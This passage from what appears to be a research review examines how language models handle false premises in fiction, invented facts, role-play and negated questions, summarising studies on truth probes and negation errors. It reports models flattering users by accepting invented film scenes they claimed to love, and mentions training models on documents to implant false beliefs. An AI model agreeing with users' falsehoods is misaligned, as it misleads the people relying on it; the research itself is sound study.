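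The models averaged 54% on the questions written directly and 86% on those based on a hidden paragraph, compared with 25% for random guessing. Since no choice is correct, these scores measure how often one model picks the answer another invented. A high score therefore suggests that the answering model did not challenge the premise.

Zhou and colleagues could not fully explain the agreement. When they tried 340 of the questions themselves, they did much worse than the models. The choice marked as correct was often the longest, especially in the questions based on paragraphs, but always picking the longest would not have produced such high scores. The untuned base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B scored about as well as their instruction-tuned versions, while most older models, including one with 20 billion parameters, scored near chance. The researchers suspect the cause is the text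 that recent models were trained on.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify the fiction. In one test, they added a fifth answer choice, that nobody could answer the question because the concept does not exist. In another, they showed a model the hidden paragraph and asked whether it described a real concept. On average, the models classified the concepts as unreal much more often than they picked the fifth choice for the matching questions. The researchers conclude that models can often identify fiction when asked but fail to use that ability when answering questions.

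This fits Jung and Gonen's finding that models made up less about invented names when asked whether the thing existed. But the model was given a whole paragraph in one test and only a question in the other, so it had more evidence in the first that the concept was invented. The experiment also had no real concepts as controls, so a model could have scored perfectly by always saying "no", as it could have on Jung and Gonen's existence questions.

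In a variant of the experiment, the models wrote questions about details of imagined short stories, such as what message was hidden in a locket that "Sarah" found in a basement, and then models answered them without seeing a story. The only honest reply is that the answer depends on the story, but the models answered 84% of the questions. They agreed with the question's writer 54% of the time, or 58% if the writer had first composed the story. The instruction to give only the letter of an answer discouraged abstention, although some models declined many of the other questions under the same instruction. Claude 3 Opus, for example, answered only 44% of the direct questions about made-up concepts.

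### Stories the model already knows

When a question is about a published story, its wording can affect whether the model answers about the story or about the real world. In *Reliability Check*, Khatun and Brown (2023) gave 1,268 statements to text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3.5 series, and forced it to answer "yes" or "no". The statements included 88 about fiction and legend, such as "The Hobbits live in Middle Earth". The question was "Is this true?" in some prompts and "Is this true in the real world?" in others.

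The longer question changed the model's answer to 17 of the 88 fiction statements (19.3%). Errors fell from 21 to 5 among the roughly 87 with an answer key. But the key generally marks statements about fictional things as false, which is debatable for the shorter question. Someone who says that hobbits live in Middle-earth is normally talking about Tolkien's books, so the statement carries Lewis's unspoken "in the fiction" and "yes" is a good answer. Many of the 21 errors may therefore have been correct answers to a question about the story. In some of its longer replies, the model called a statement true "in folklore", which supports this reading.

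The phrase "in the real world" lowered the model's error rate on fiction by 18 percentage points but raised it by about 5 points on statements that Khatun and Brown classed as facts, from 7 errors to 16 out of about 164. Most of these statements are true, so the phrase seems to have made the model more inclined to say "no" in general. For example, it denied that Earth is the only known planet with intelligent life and then explained that scientists have found no life elsewhere. The phrase probably also helped the model separate fiction from fact, because the error rate fell much more on fiction than it rose on facts.

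In a follow-up, *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, Khatun and Brown (2024) put 885 of these statements to nine models and read the replies by hand. No model was fully consistent across four wordings, which again included "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" The most consistent were Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4 Turbo. The study treated those two questions as equivalent, which is reasonable for a statement about butter but not for one about hobbits, where a careful model might answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second. This objection has limited force because the contradictions were most common on controversies and misconceptions.

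Khatun and Brown then asked four of the models for short stories in which a given statement was true. Every story based on a fiction statement followed the same plot, in which nobody believes in, say, unicorns until someone finds one. None was set in a world where unicorns had always been ordinary. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models lack a stable picture of a world that they can alter. A more charitable interpretation is that the models were changing our world as little as the request allowed, since a world with one hidden unicorn differs less from ours than a world full of them.

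#### False scenes from real films

*What About the Scene With the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Datta and colleagues, 2025) contains the most direct test of false premises about fiction, a three-step method called HAUNT that uses 1,000 popular films and 1,000 novels. First, each of five models wrote two true statements and two false ones about each work. Next, each model judged the statements as true or false, or answered "I don't know". Finally, the researchers told each model in conversation about two favourite scenes, which they took from the false statements that model had written.

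In a separate experiment on the films, models were asked about "the scene with the Hitler reference", then told in a second message that the scene did exist. About 11.6% of the films mention Hitler or the Nazis, so the questions about those films serve as controls.

| Model | Own film statements judged correctly | Own false scenes accepted in conversation | Hitler scene confirmed, films that mention him | Hitler scene confirmed, other films |
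|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 93% | Very few | 30% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 97% | 11% | 77% | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 13% | 89% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 59% | 83% | 52% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 92% | 65% | 96% | 75% |

(The first column of percentages leaves out "I don't know" answers. The last column is a calculation from the precision and recall that Dutta and colleagues report.)

DeepSeek's model judged 92% of its own statements correctly but accepted 65% of its own false scenes when a user claimed to love them. It had usually identified these falsehoods when asked directly, so ignorance of the films cannot explain most of these failures. Gemini showed the same pattern and often praised the user's taste, for example by calling an invented scene from the Indian film *3 Idiots* a "fantastic choice". When a user mentioned a scene in which the hero of *The Shawshank Redemption* is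 recaptured, GPT-5 replied that the film has no such scene. A later version of the study, *What About the Scene With the Hitler Reference?* (Dutta, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), added six open models and found that they did considerably worse than the strongest commercial ones.

The Hitler question complicates this ranking. Claude rarely confirmed a scene that doesn't exist, but it also failed to confirm one in 70% of the films that do mention Hitler. Its confirmation rate was 23 percentage points higher for films that mention Hitler than for films that don't, compared with 24 for GPT-5 and 21 for DeepSeek. The three models therefore seem to have been about equally good at telling the films apart, and differed mainly in how readily they agreed with the user. Grok did best, with a gap of 43 points. These figures are rough, because the researchers searched subtitles and scripts for a few words,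 and a model that confirmed a real reference may still have invented the scene around it.

GPT-5 accepted only 13% of its own false scenes but confirmed 65% of the nonexistent Hitler scenes. This is probably because a false scene usually contradicts something memorable, such as the hero's escape, while a passing mention of Hitler wouldn't contradict most plots. A model would need to remember the entire script to reject the mention. The premise is therefore closer to unverifiable than to false for the model, and its best reply would be that it doesn't recall such a scene.

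### Invented facts in the prompt

When the prompt supplies the invented facts, recent models mostly follow them. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles, asking 12 questions about each. They also made ten fictitious versions of each article by replacing its people, places, dates and numbers while keeping its structure. For instance, if an article gave a total and its parts, the new numbers still had to add up. Each question therefore required the same reasoning as its fictitious counterparts.

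Every model was less accurate on the fictitious versions, by 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, fell from 95.7% to 92.3%, so its error rate rose from 4.3% to 7.7%. The drops were larger on questions where the right answer changed along with the article and finding it required inference other than arithmetic or working with dates. On these questions, the drop reached 15.7 points for one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct.

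Models that failed on a fictitious article rarely gave the answer from the real one. On reasoning questions, only 1 to 3% of the wrong answers matched the answer to the original question. Unfamiliar names and numbers seem to have made the reasoning harder in some other way, which Tighidet and colleagues do not identify. Giving one model, GPT-OSS-20B, more room to reason did not close the gap between real and fictitious articles.

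Articles that mixed real and invented details were even harder. In the models tested on them, accuracy fell as the share of replaced details rose towards half, then partly recovered as the articles became entirely fictitious. The story of Napoleon's telephone is also a mixture, with a real emperor, a real battle and an impossible telephone, so a story about an invented emperor might be easier for a model to follow.

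Tighidet and colleagues also asked questions that the articles did not answer. They found only weak evidence that an invented article makes it easier for a model to abstain, which would be expected because the model has no stored facts to fill the gap with. With invented articles, correct abstentions rose by 4.2 points in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct but fell by 5.5 in OLMo-3-7B-Think, another version of the same small model.

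*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (Kochelka, Papáček et al., 2026) found an even smaller effect on a simpler task. Nine open models turned short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects into sentences. The lists were factual, fictional (with invented names) or counterfactual (with real names in the wrong places). Another model, Kimi K3, scored how faithfully each text reproduced its list, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average score was 0.030 lower for the fictional lists and 0.049 lower for the counterfactual lists than for the factual ones.

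Even these penalties may come from the judge rather than from the models that wrote the texts. On a shared sample, Kimi K3 scored factual lists 0.35 points higher than human annotators did, but counterfactual lists only 0.16 points higher. This 0.19-point difference is larger than the penalty itself. With DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge, the counterfactual penalty grew to 0.177, but DeepSeek's scores agreed much less with the human scores.

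These models often lacked the local knowledge they would have needed to override a list. When asked to class the lists as factual, fictional or counterfactual, the best model was right 54% of the time, and the smallest ones did about as well as guessing. This may explain part of the small effect, but probably not all of it, because the large models' answers hardly changed when they classed a list as counterfactual. They scored 4.92 on those lists and 4.94 on the lists they classed as factual.

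Models occasionally contradicted the list. When a counterfactual list dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the true date. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl, because Kryl had not yet been born. These corrections would be good answers to a real-world question, but they count as errors here because the task was to reproduce the list.

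### A character who answers

A prompt can also keep the same question but change who answers it. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) started with trivia questions that three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters had answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again in several new settings. In one, Alice, the smarter of two students, puts exam questions to Bob, who only needs to pass. That prompt also contained deliberate typing errors and advice that guessing is better than leaving a blank.

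| Model | TriviaQA, realistic request | TriviaQA, Alice and Bob | Natural Questions, realistic request | Natural Questions, Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 12.3% |

(The percentages are wrong answers to questions from two collections that the model had previously answered correctly.)

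The fictional scene raised the error rate by 0.5 to 3.3 percentage points over an ordinary request, so most of the errors in the scene were matched by errors without it. Prompts that told the models to be accurate produced nearly as many errors as the scene did. The small increase could come from the character, the low pass mark or the typing errors, since the prompt combines all three. Some wrong answers may also suit the story, because Bob is supposed to be the weaker student.

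HACK uses ordinary trivia questions rather than questions built on false premises, so it does not measure premise-checking. But its results suggest that a fictional speaker alone has little effect on these models' answers about facts they otherwise state reliably.

### Why the effects differ so much

The results range from models accepting 65% of false film scenes to a penalty of 0.03 points on a five-point scale. Part of the difference comes from what each study counts. An average score can stay high even when a few texts fail completely. For example, a drop of 0.049 points could mean that every text got slightly worse, or that about one in 80 fell from 5 to 1. Acceptance rates look much larger because the researchers counted only the prompts that contained a falsehood.

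The studies also differ in whether the prompt contains the answer. MemoReason and the Czech and Slovak study gave the models all the information they needed, so the models only had to read carefully. The questions about the Zorban faith and about films came with no text to consult, so a model had to recall the work or recognize that it had no information about the subject, which was harder than agreeing or guessing.

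How the user presents the falsehood seems to matter even more, and the evidence is stronger because it comes from comparisons within a single study. When asked to judge its own film statements, DeepSeek's model got 8% wrong, but it accepted 65% of the false ones when a user described them as favourite scenes. The film and the model were the same in both cases. Although the statements were about fiction, the failure resembles the agreement with users seen in the plain questions about German politics.

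A model is sometimes right to change its answer. Text-davinci-003 was right to say that hobbits live in Middle-earth but not in the real world, because the extra words had changed the question. In HACK, the right answer stayed the same, so nearly every change was for the worse. None of these studies asked the same false-premise question with and without a story that makes the premise true, so comparing their figures cannot isolate the effect of the story.

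## What a fictional context changes inside the model

A model that reads the telephone story and answers "at dawn" may now represent "Napoleon had a telephone" as true, or it may still represent it as false and just report what the story contains. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they try to find out with truth probes, small programs that estimate from a model's internal numbers whether a statement is true.

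### How a truth probe works

To build a probe, researchers write statements they know to be true or false, run each one through the model and record the numbers it computes at one layer, usually at the last word or full stop. They then look for a pattern that separates the true statements from the false ones. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to find it. The simplest is to subtract the average numbers for false statements from the average for true ones. Logistic regression adjusts a weight for each number until the weighted sum predicts well whether a statement is true. A third method, contrast-consistent search, needs no true/false labels. It takes pairs of a statement and its denial, and looks for a pattern that assigns the two statements confident probabilities that add up to 1.

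Real models use thousands of numbers per word, but an imaginary model with two is enough to show the subtraction method.

| Statement | Model's numbers | Score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 3, 1 | 14 | 1.2 |
| Ice is frozen water (true) | 1, 1 | 6 | 0.8 |
| Paris is in Spain (false) | −3, −2 | −16 | −0.3 |
| Ice is frozen milk (false) | −1, 0 | −4 | 0.3 |
| Napoleon had a telephone, on its own | −2, 0 | −8 | 0.1 |
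| Napoleon had a telephone, after the story | −1, 1 | −2 | 0.4 |

The true statements average (2, 1) and the false ones (−2, −1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (4, 2), the "truth direction", so a statement's score is four times its first number plus twice its second. The last column rescales the scores so that the average false statement gets 0 and the average true one gets 1. In this example, the story raises the telephone claim's score by 0.3 but leaves it closer to the false statements than to the true ones.

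For a yes/no question, researchers can score both answers with a probe and subtract the false answer's score from the true answer's. If "No, Napoleon had no telephone" scores 5 and "Yes, he had one" scores −3, the margin is 8. If a conversation changes these scores to −1 and 2, the margin falls to −3, which means the probe now scores the false answer higher.

### What a probe can mistake for truth

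A probe may pick up anything that tends to accompany truth in its training statements. True statements are often more plausible than false ones, more widely believed and a better fit with the surrounding text. Schouten and colleagues summarize earlier criticisms of this kind, including that a probe may track what a person mentioned in the text would believe. Some early probes also failed on statements containing "not", even after training on them.

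A probe may also track the expected answer instead of the true one. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, showed this with Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave it a prompt in which a user declares "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, followed by two examples, including one in which the model says that the Earth is larger than the sun. Gemma's accuracy on basic factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%, as intended. But the probe also began scoring false answers above true ones, so it had probably been tracking which answer suited the conversation. The researchers then trained a stricter probe on both ordinary and opposite-day prompts and used it for their main experiments.

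### Conversations and stories

Lampinen and colleagues trained this probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and read Gemma's numbers as it processed "Yes" or "No" as its own answer. Half the questions had "yes" as the right answer, so a habit of saying "no" would not be mistaken for knowledge. They then preceded each question with a scripted conversation, presented as if Gemma had taken part in it. In one script, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, it describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

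| Gemma's accuracy on questions about | No conversation | After the consciousness script | After the chakra script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system it is | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Its consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | Not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | Not reported | 0% |

The probe showed the same pattern. Its margin stayed about the same for basic facts but became negative for questions on each script's topic. The chakra script is better evidence than the consciousness script, because the consciousness questions were scored on the assumption that the model has no experiences, which is hard to verify.

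These changes were partly reversible. In a script where two models argue about whether they are conscious, the readings shifted back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. When the researchers ended the chakra script with the model criticizing its earlier answers, the margin moved back considerably but did not become positive. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that Gemma was playing a role rather than changing what it knew. The reversals support this, although the added criticism also gave Gemma the information that its earlier answers were misleading.

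Explicit fiction changed the readings far less than the consciousness conversation did. The researchers wrote two exchanges in which a user asks for a science-fiction story and the model supplies one. After a story about a civilization inside the sun, the readings on related questions hardly changed. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious.

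If this holds for the telephone story, a model that has just read it should still represent the real Napoleon as having no telephone. However, the evidence comes from two stories and one main model. The fictional label is also not the only difference between the stories and the conversations, because in the conversations Gemma appeared to have made the claims itself, in the first person and over several turns. The questions also came after the story had ended, so they are most naturally read as questions about the real world. The experiment therefore does not show what happens inside a model when it answers questions about the story.

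Labelling the same text as true or false would isolate the effect of the label. *Believe It or Not* (2025) tested something similar by training models on documents that asserted false facts. Some documents opened with a warning that their contents were false or an instruction to pretend they were true. These labels weakened the resulting beliefs only when the falsehoods were egregious. The paper suggests that training on labelled egregious falsehoods mainly affects a "roleplay-like portion" of the model. Models still came to believe more plausible falsehoods, so a label that works in a prompt may do little to prevent false beliefs when it appears in training data.

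### Playing a character

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied role-play more directly, mainly with Llama 3.3 70B. They had the model play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and a generic Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they wrote 120 false statements the person would have believed, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and 120 false statements on similar topics that the person would have rejected. If a role affects what the model represents as true, scores for the first group should rise relative to the second.

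Llama identified itself as the character in every test whenever it was instructed to play that person. Under this instruction, the probe scored falsehoods the character would have believed higher than other falsehoods, for all 15 characters. But this difference was small compared with the gap between the scores of true and false statements.

The researchers also changed the model through training, then challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." The table shows how much scores changed, on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1.

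| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the falsehood | Reasoned from it on a later question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Longer character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is a comparison case, emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful answers makes a model behave badly much more widely. Its probe score comes from statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people who committed them, so it is not directly comparable with the scores for Darwin's beliefs. Still, the table shows that a model can play a character convincingly with almost no change in its probe score. After the lightest training, the model often withdrew a claim while staying in character.

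The probe seems to measure something related to commitment. In the models with light character training, the chance of defending a statement rose from about 7% when its score was fairly low to 27% when it was fairly high. But the scores also seem to reflect plausibility. Falsehoods the characters would have believed averaged 0.43 after that training, a rise of 0.05, so they started at about 0.38, well above the average for ordinary false statements. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may respond to coherence or likelihood when a falsehood sounds reasonable. Their main results also concern historical people, and fictional characters such as Gandalf and Sherlock Holmes served only as controls.

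These small changes are hard to reconcile with the reversals in Gemma. One likely reason for the difference is that Gemma's scripts had it argue for the same claims it was then asked about, whereas Llama received separate statements. The probes and models also differed. The statement's position matters less, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put it in the model's turn instead of the user's. In both studies, a challenge could undo much of the effect of role-play.

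### When context turns the truth direction

A probe built from isolated statements can also fail because a story changes how the model separates true from false. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured how context changes this separation in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. For each statement, they subtracted the model's activations just before a false completion from those just before a true one. They did this with and without a relevant text in the prompt and compared the results.

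Suppose the difference between true and false statements is (4, 2) without a story and (3, 6) with one. The story turns this difference by about 37 degrees and makes it 1.5 times as long. If the story instead changed it to (−2, 4), it would turn by 90 degrees and keep its original length. The model would then separate true from false statements as widely as it does without the story, but a probe that still used (4, 2) would detect no difference between them.

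In all four models, the angle between the directions with and without context was nearly 90 degrees in the early layers and much smaller in the middle ones. In later layers, it levelled off or grew again, depending on the model and the text. Texts that contradicted what the model had learned in training generally turned the direction more than texts that agreed with it, so the telephone story might turn it more than an accurate account of Waterloo would.

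But a large turn does not prove that a model has used the information in the text. For statements about films, the right plot synopsis turned Llama's direction 7 degrees more than a random Wikipedia passage did, and Mistral's 13 degrees more. In Qwen, the random passage turned the direction 12 degrees more than the synopsis did. The synopses changed the direction's length only slightly in the final layer, by factors of 0.96 to 1.13. Adarsh and colleagues also found no consistent link between these changes and the probabilities the models gave to "True" and "False" as answers.

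The probe still worked on basic facts after the chakra conversation, so the change must have been at least partly specific to the topic and not only a general turn of the truth direction. Interventions can fail in a similar way. Lampinen and colleagues shifted Gemma's internal activations in a direction that normally made it answer "yes" more often, but after the chakra script the same shift made it lean towards "no" on questions about chakras.

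### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with a single scale has to place every statement somewhere between false and true. A claim about an unknown city might score 0.2 and look false, even if the model has no information about the city. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, therefore add a third category. A statement φ counts as neither true nor false for a model with stored knowledge K if K gives too little support to both φ and its denial:

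P(φ | K) < ζ and P(¬φ | K) < ξ

Here ζ and ξ are thresholds for sufficient support. "Cleopatra sneezed on her tenth birthday" would belong in the third category. If a model knows when Bell patented the telephone, that knowledge supports denying "Napoleon had a telephone", so this statement would fall outside the category. The third category is therefore about missing knowledge, unlike Strawson's truth-value gap, which can arise even when all the facts are known.

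The researchers tested 16 open models on statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For statements that were neither true nor false, they used invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They trained separate detectors for true, false and neither, using every word of the statement, and combined the three into a single probe. This probe distinguished the categories better than ordinary true/false probes, which often classified the invented statements as true or false with high confidence. The patterns for true and false were not exact opposites, so a low score for "true" is not the same as a high score for "false".

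Some models had an internal signal for missing knowledge that their answers did not reflect. When Qwen 2.5 14B had to choose between true, false and neither in a multiple-choice prompt, it chose "false" too often. This is consistent with the idea that a bare "no" sometimes means "I don't know". However, every statement in the "neither" category contained invented names, so the detector for this signal may have learned to recognize unfamiliar names rather than missing knowledge in general. A statement about Cleopatra sneezing would be a harder test because her name is famous and only the event is unknown.

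*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* compared invented names with well-known fictional ones in 21 models. The researchers began each prompt with 100 statements of one kind, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", then asked whether an ordinary true statement was correct. The table shows how often a typical model stopped calling a statement true when the 100 statements were added.

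| Statements added to the prompt | True city statements abandoned | True word definitions abandoned |
|---|---|---|
| Newly invented | 51–53% | 49–67% |
| From published fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From published fiction, and true there | 17% | 29% |

Familiar fiction disrupted the models less, perhaps because they could recognize it as fiction. A statement counted as "abandoned" if the model now classified it as either false or neither true nor false, so some models may just have become more cautious after reading 100 claims about places they had never encountered.

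The study's internal version produced far smaller changes, below 2% for cities and below 8% for word definitions. But it differed from the experiment that measured the models' answers. The researchers relabelled fictional or invented statements as true and retrained the probe, and the model never read those statements before the true ones. The result therefore cannot show how fiction in a prompt changes the model's internal numbers, or whether the models' beliefs survived while their answers changed.

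### Separating real things from fictional ones

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* used a Jacobian lens, as in the Minerva study, to turn Qwen3-8B's internal numbers into words when its prompt stated a true or false fact. At the end of a false fact, an average of 0.53 words out of the top ten were "false", "wrong", "mistaken" or similar, compared with 0.01 for true facts. Qwen's answers sometimes went along with the false facts but nearly always attributed them to the prompt. After two objections, its answers still supported the false fact in only 0.6% of conversations.

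The researchers then tried to train Qwen to believe anything placed in a special tag. They used documents that treated false facts as true, each preceded by its fact in the tag. For new false facts, the count of falsity words fell to 0.01, and the model held its position after two objections in 47% of conversations. A new lens fitted to the trained model gave similar readings, so an outdated lens does not explain the drop. Even so, the absence of words like "wrong" is weaker evidence of belief than their presence is of doubt.

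The study also measured how well this training preserved the difference between real and fictional things. From the "real" or "fictional" completions described earlier, the researchers calculated p, the probability that a thing is real:

p = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

If the model gives "real" a probability of 0.18 and "fictional" 0.02, then p is 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.02) = 0.9. "Reality separation" is the average p for real things minus the average p for fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1. The newly invented things included the Ondari River, which was paired with the real Irrawaddy.

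| Version of Qwen3-8B | Separation, famous fiction | Separation, new inventions | Average p for new inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.992 | 0.938 | 0.008 |
| Trained to believe tagged facts | 0.985 | 0.842 | 0.116 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.925 | 0.620 | 0.343 |

All three versions continued to recognize the real things, with average p values of about 0.95 or higher. The loss came almost entirely from accepting inventions as real. As in the familiarity study, famous fiction was less likely to be mistaken for reality than unfamiliar inventions, probably because the model had learned that Hogwarts is fictional but knew nothing about the Ondari River. The original model called nearly all the inventions fictional, which was the right answer in this test, but the test had no option for saying that it had never heard of them. Reality separation is also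 based on the model's choice of words, so it does not directly measure the model's internal state.

### Truth in the story and truth in fact

Studies of models' internal activations all find that a model can repeat or act out a false claim while its activations still represent the claim as false. The exceptions, where that representation changes, involve more than an ordinary story, such as extra training or a long conversation in which the model seems to have argued for the claim. Even then, a probe cannot show whether the model now treats the claim as true in the real world or only accepts it within the text.

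An experiment by Schouten and colleagues shows why these are hard to separate. They told older models, from the Llama 2 and OLMo families, that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly described a picture, then probed the claim that the children were wet. The probes generally responded to such information, as they should, since the second claim follows from the first. Shifting the models' numbers for the first claim along the truth direction also changed the score for the second, so the direction seems to play a part in the inference. But the models were given no picture, so a higher score meant only that the claim was true given the description. The probes also responded to unrelated sentences, which should have made no difference.

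A high score for "Napoleon had a telephone" after the telephone story could likewise mean only that the claim is true within the story. Researchers could check this by following the same story with a question about the story and one about the real world, then comparing the readings. They would also need to test claims that a question takes for granted, since Lampinen and colleagues asked about the disputed claims directly and Sturgeon and colleagues scored them as plain statements. Minerva was much more likely to go along with a falsehood when the question took it for granted, so a probe that detects "Napoleon had a telephone" as false may not give the same reading for "When did Napoleon's telephone ring?"

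## How negating a question changes the answer

Adding "not" to "When did Napoleon's telephone ring?" changes the question but keeps the false premise that Napoleon had a telephone. Most research on how models handle "not" uses questions with true premises, which separates the effect of the word from the effect of a false premise. Both the right answer and the usual mistake depend on the kind of request.

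| Request | Plain version | Version with "not" | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | What is the capital of Spain? ("Madrid") | What is not the capital of Spain? (any other city) | "Madrid" again |
| Statement to judge | Admiral Aylmer took command in North America in 1783. (false) | Admiral Aylmer did not take command in North America in 1783. (true) | "False" again |
| Yes/no question | Is this a question about courts? ("Yes") | This is not a question about courts, correct? ("No") | An answer that depends on the wording |

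### Birds that cannot fly

Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, gave early language models 42,867 sentences with a missing word, with and without "not". The largest BERT model, which Google had trained to fill such gaps, completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly". It named Paris both as the city where Marcel Oopa died and as the city where he did not die. It occasionally gave a sensible answer to a negated sentence, such as "Ferrari" for "Lexus is not owned by ___".

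This model's top answer stayed the same after negation in 0.3% to 54% of cases, depending on the kind of fact. Another early model, a version of ELMo, repeated its top answer up to 89% of the time. The rest of each model's ranking of possible words also changed little. Replacing "Einstein" with "Newton" in a sentence generally changed BERT's ranking more than adding "not" did.

Kassner and Schütze suspected that models see too few negated sentences in training. To test this, they trained a smaller BERT from scratch on an artificial text with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. It correctly completed about 90% of the sentences from its training text but only about 20% of new ones, so the rarity of negation cannot be the whole explanation. After further training to label sentences true or false, it labelled every new sentence correctly. BERT could therefore learn the effect of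 "not" from labelled sentences, although it had not learned it by filling in missing words.

Later models could explain their answers, so they could also correct a false premise. *Investigating and Addressing Hallucinations of LLMs in Tasks Involving Negation* (Varshney, Raj and colleagues, 2024) tested three instruction-tuned models, each with 13 billion parameters, by having them complete 150 sentences in which "not" created a false premise. One began "Saturn is not the second largest planet in our solar system because", and a good reply points out that Saturn is the second largest. One bad reply to another prompt stated that golf balls are about 25% larger than basketballs. Llama-2-chat corrected the premise in 47% of its replies, Orca-2 in 40% and Vicuna in 22%.

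Warning Llama-2 that a prompt might be misleading and showing it examples both helped, but these measures also made it give false answers to some of the 150 control prompts with true premises. Adding web search results made it accept more false premises. The controls were a weak check because they were the same sentences without "not". A program that objected only to prompts containing "not" would have got all 300 right without any factual knowledge.

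### Repeating the answer to an open question

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on recent models. They built 105,048 pairs of prompts from six existing collections by adding "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question and changing nothing else. Two collections test general knowledge, two contain questions about pictures, and two concern invented worlds, which the next section covers.

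GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, screened the negated questions for grammar, clarity and meaning, and rejected 17% of the original 126,756 pairs. Most of the rejected questions used "never", which can turn a question about what is true into one about what has ever been true. Luna then judged the answers, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 96% of the time on a sample of one model's answers.

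To score each pair, the researchers first checked whether the model answered the plain question correctly. If it did, they checked whether adding "not" changed the answer. If the answer changed, they checked whether the new one was at least the right kind of thing, such as a city.

| Model | Plain questions answered correctly | Of these, answer repeated after "not" | Changed answers of the right kind |
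|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |

(Llama and OLMo cannot process pictures, so their averages cover four collections instead of six.)

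After answering the plain question correctly, all eight models often repeated that answer when the question was negated, in 37.4 to 71.1% of cases. When they changed their answer, they nearly always chose a suitable one. The models therefore kept track of the kind of answer required but often did not rule out the one answer that "not" excludes.

All eight models also repeated themselves more on sentences to complete, such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___", than on the other general-knowledge collection, which used full questions. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated itself 49% of the time on the sentences and 34% on the questions. The two collections cover different facts, so the format may not be the only reason for the difference.

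Some of the repetition may reflect a reasonable guess about what the user meant. People rarely ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might treat "not" as a slip. The screening tested whether each question was grammatical and clear but deliberately ignored whether anyone would ask it. This explanation seems weaker for the longer prompts, and it does not easily account for the two patterns of repetition below.

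Models were more likely to repeat an answer if they had given its words a high probability, though the strength of this link varied between the six open models tested for it. Models also gave some answers to negated questions especially often. If a model often said "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital, it was especially likely to fail when the country was France. Repetition was more common for these favourite answers in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and collection. Yoon and colleagues call this preference negation bias. It differs from negative bias, in which the favourite answer is "no".

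### How "not" leads to another answer

To find out how models arrive at an alternative answer, Yoon and colleagues examined cases where a model succeeded in doing so, mainly in Gemma 3 12B. They swapped parts of the model's internal activity between the plain and negated versions of a question and measured how far each swap moved its preference between the two answers. A score of 100% means the preference moved all the way to what it was with the other version.

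#### The signal reaches the end of the prompt

A model predicts the start of its answer from the numbers at the last position in the prompt. In Gemma, "not" had little direct effect on that position. Swapping the direct path from "not" to the last position moved the preference by only 1.3%. In the early layers, "not" mostly affected the words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of" (15.1%). In the middle layers, those words affected the last position (21.9%).

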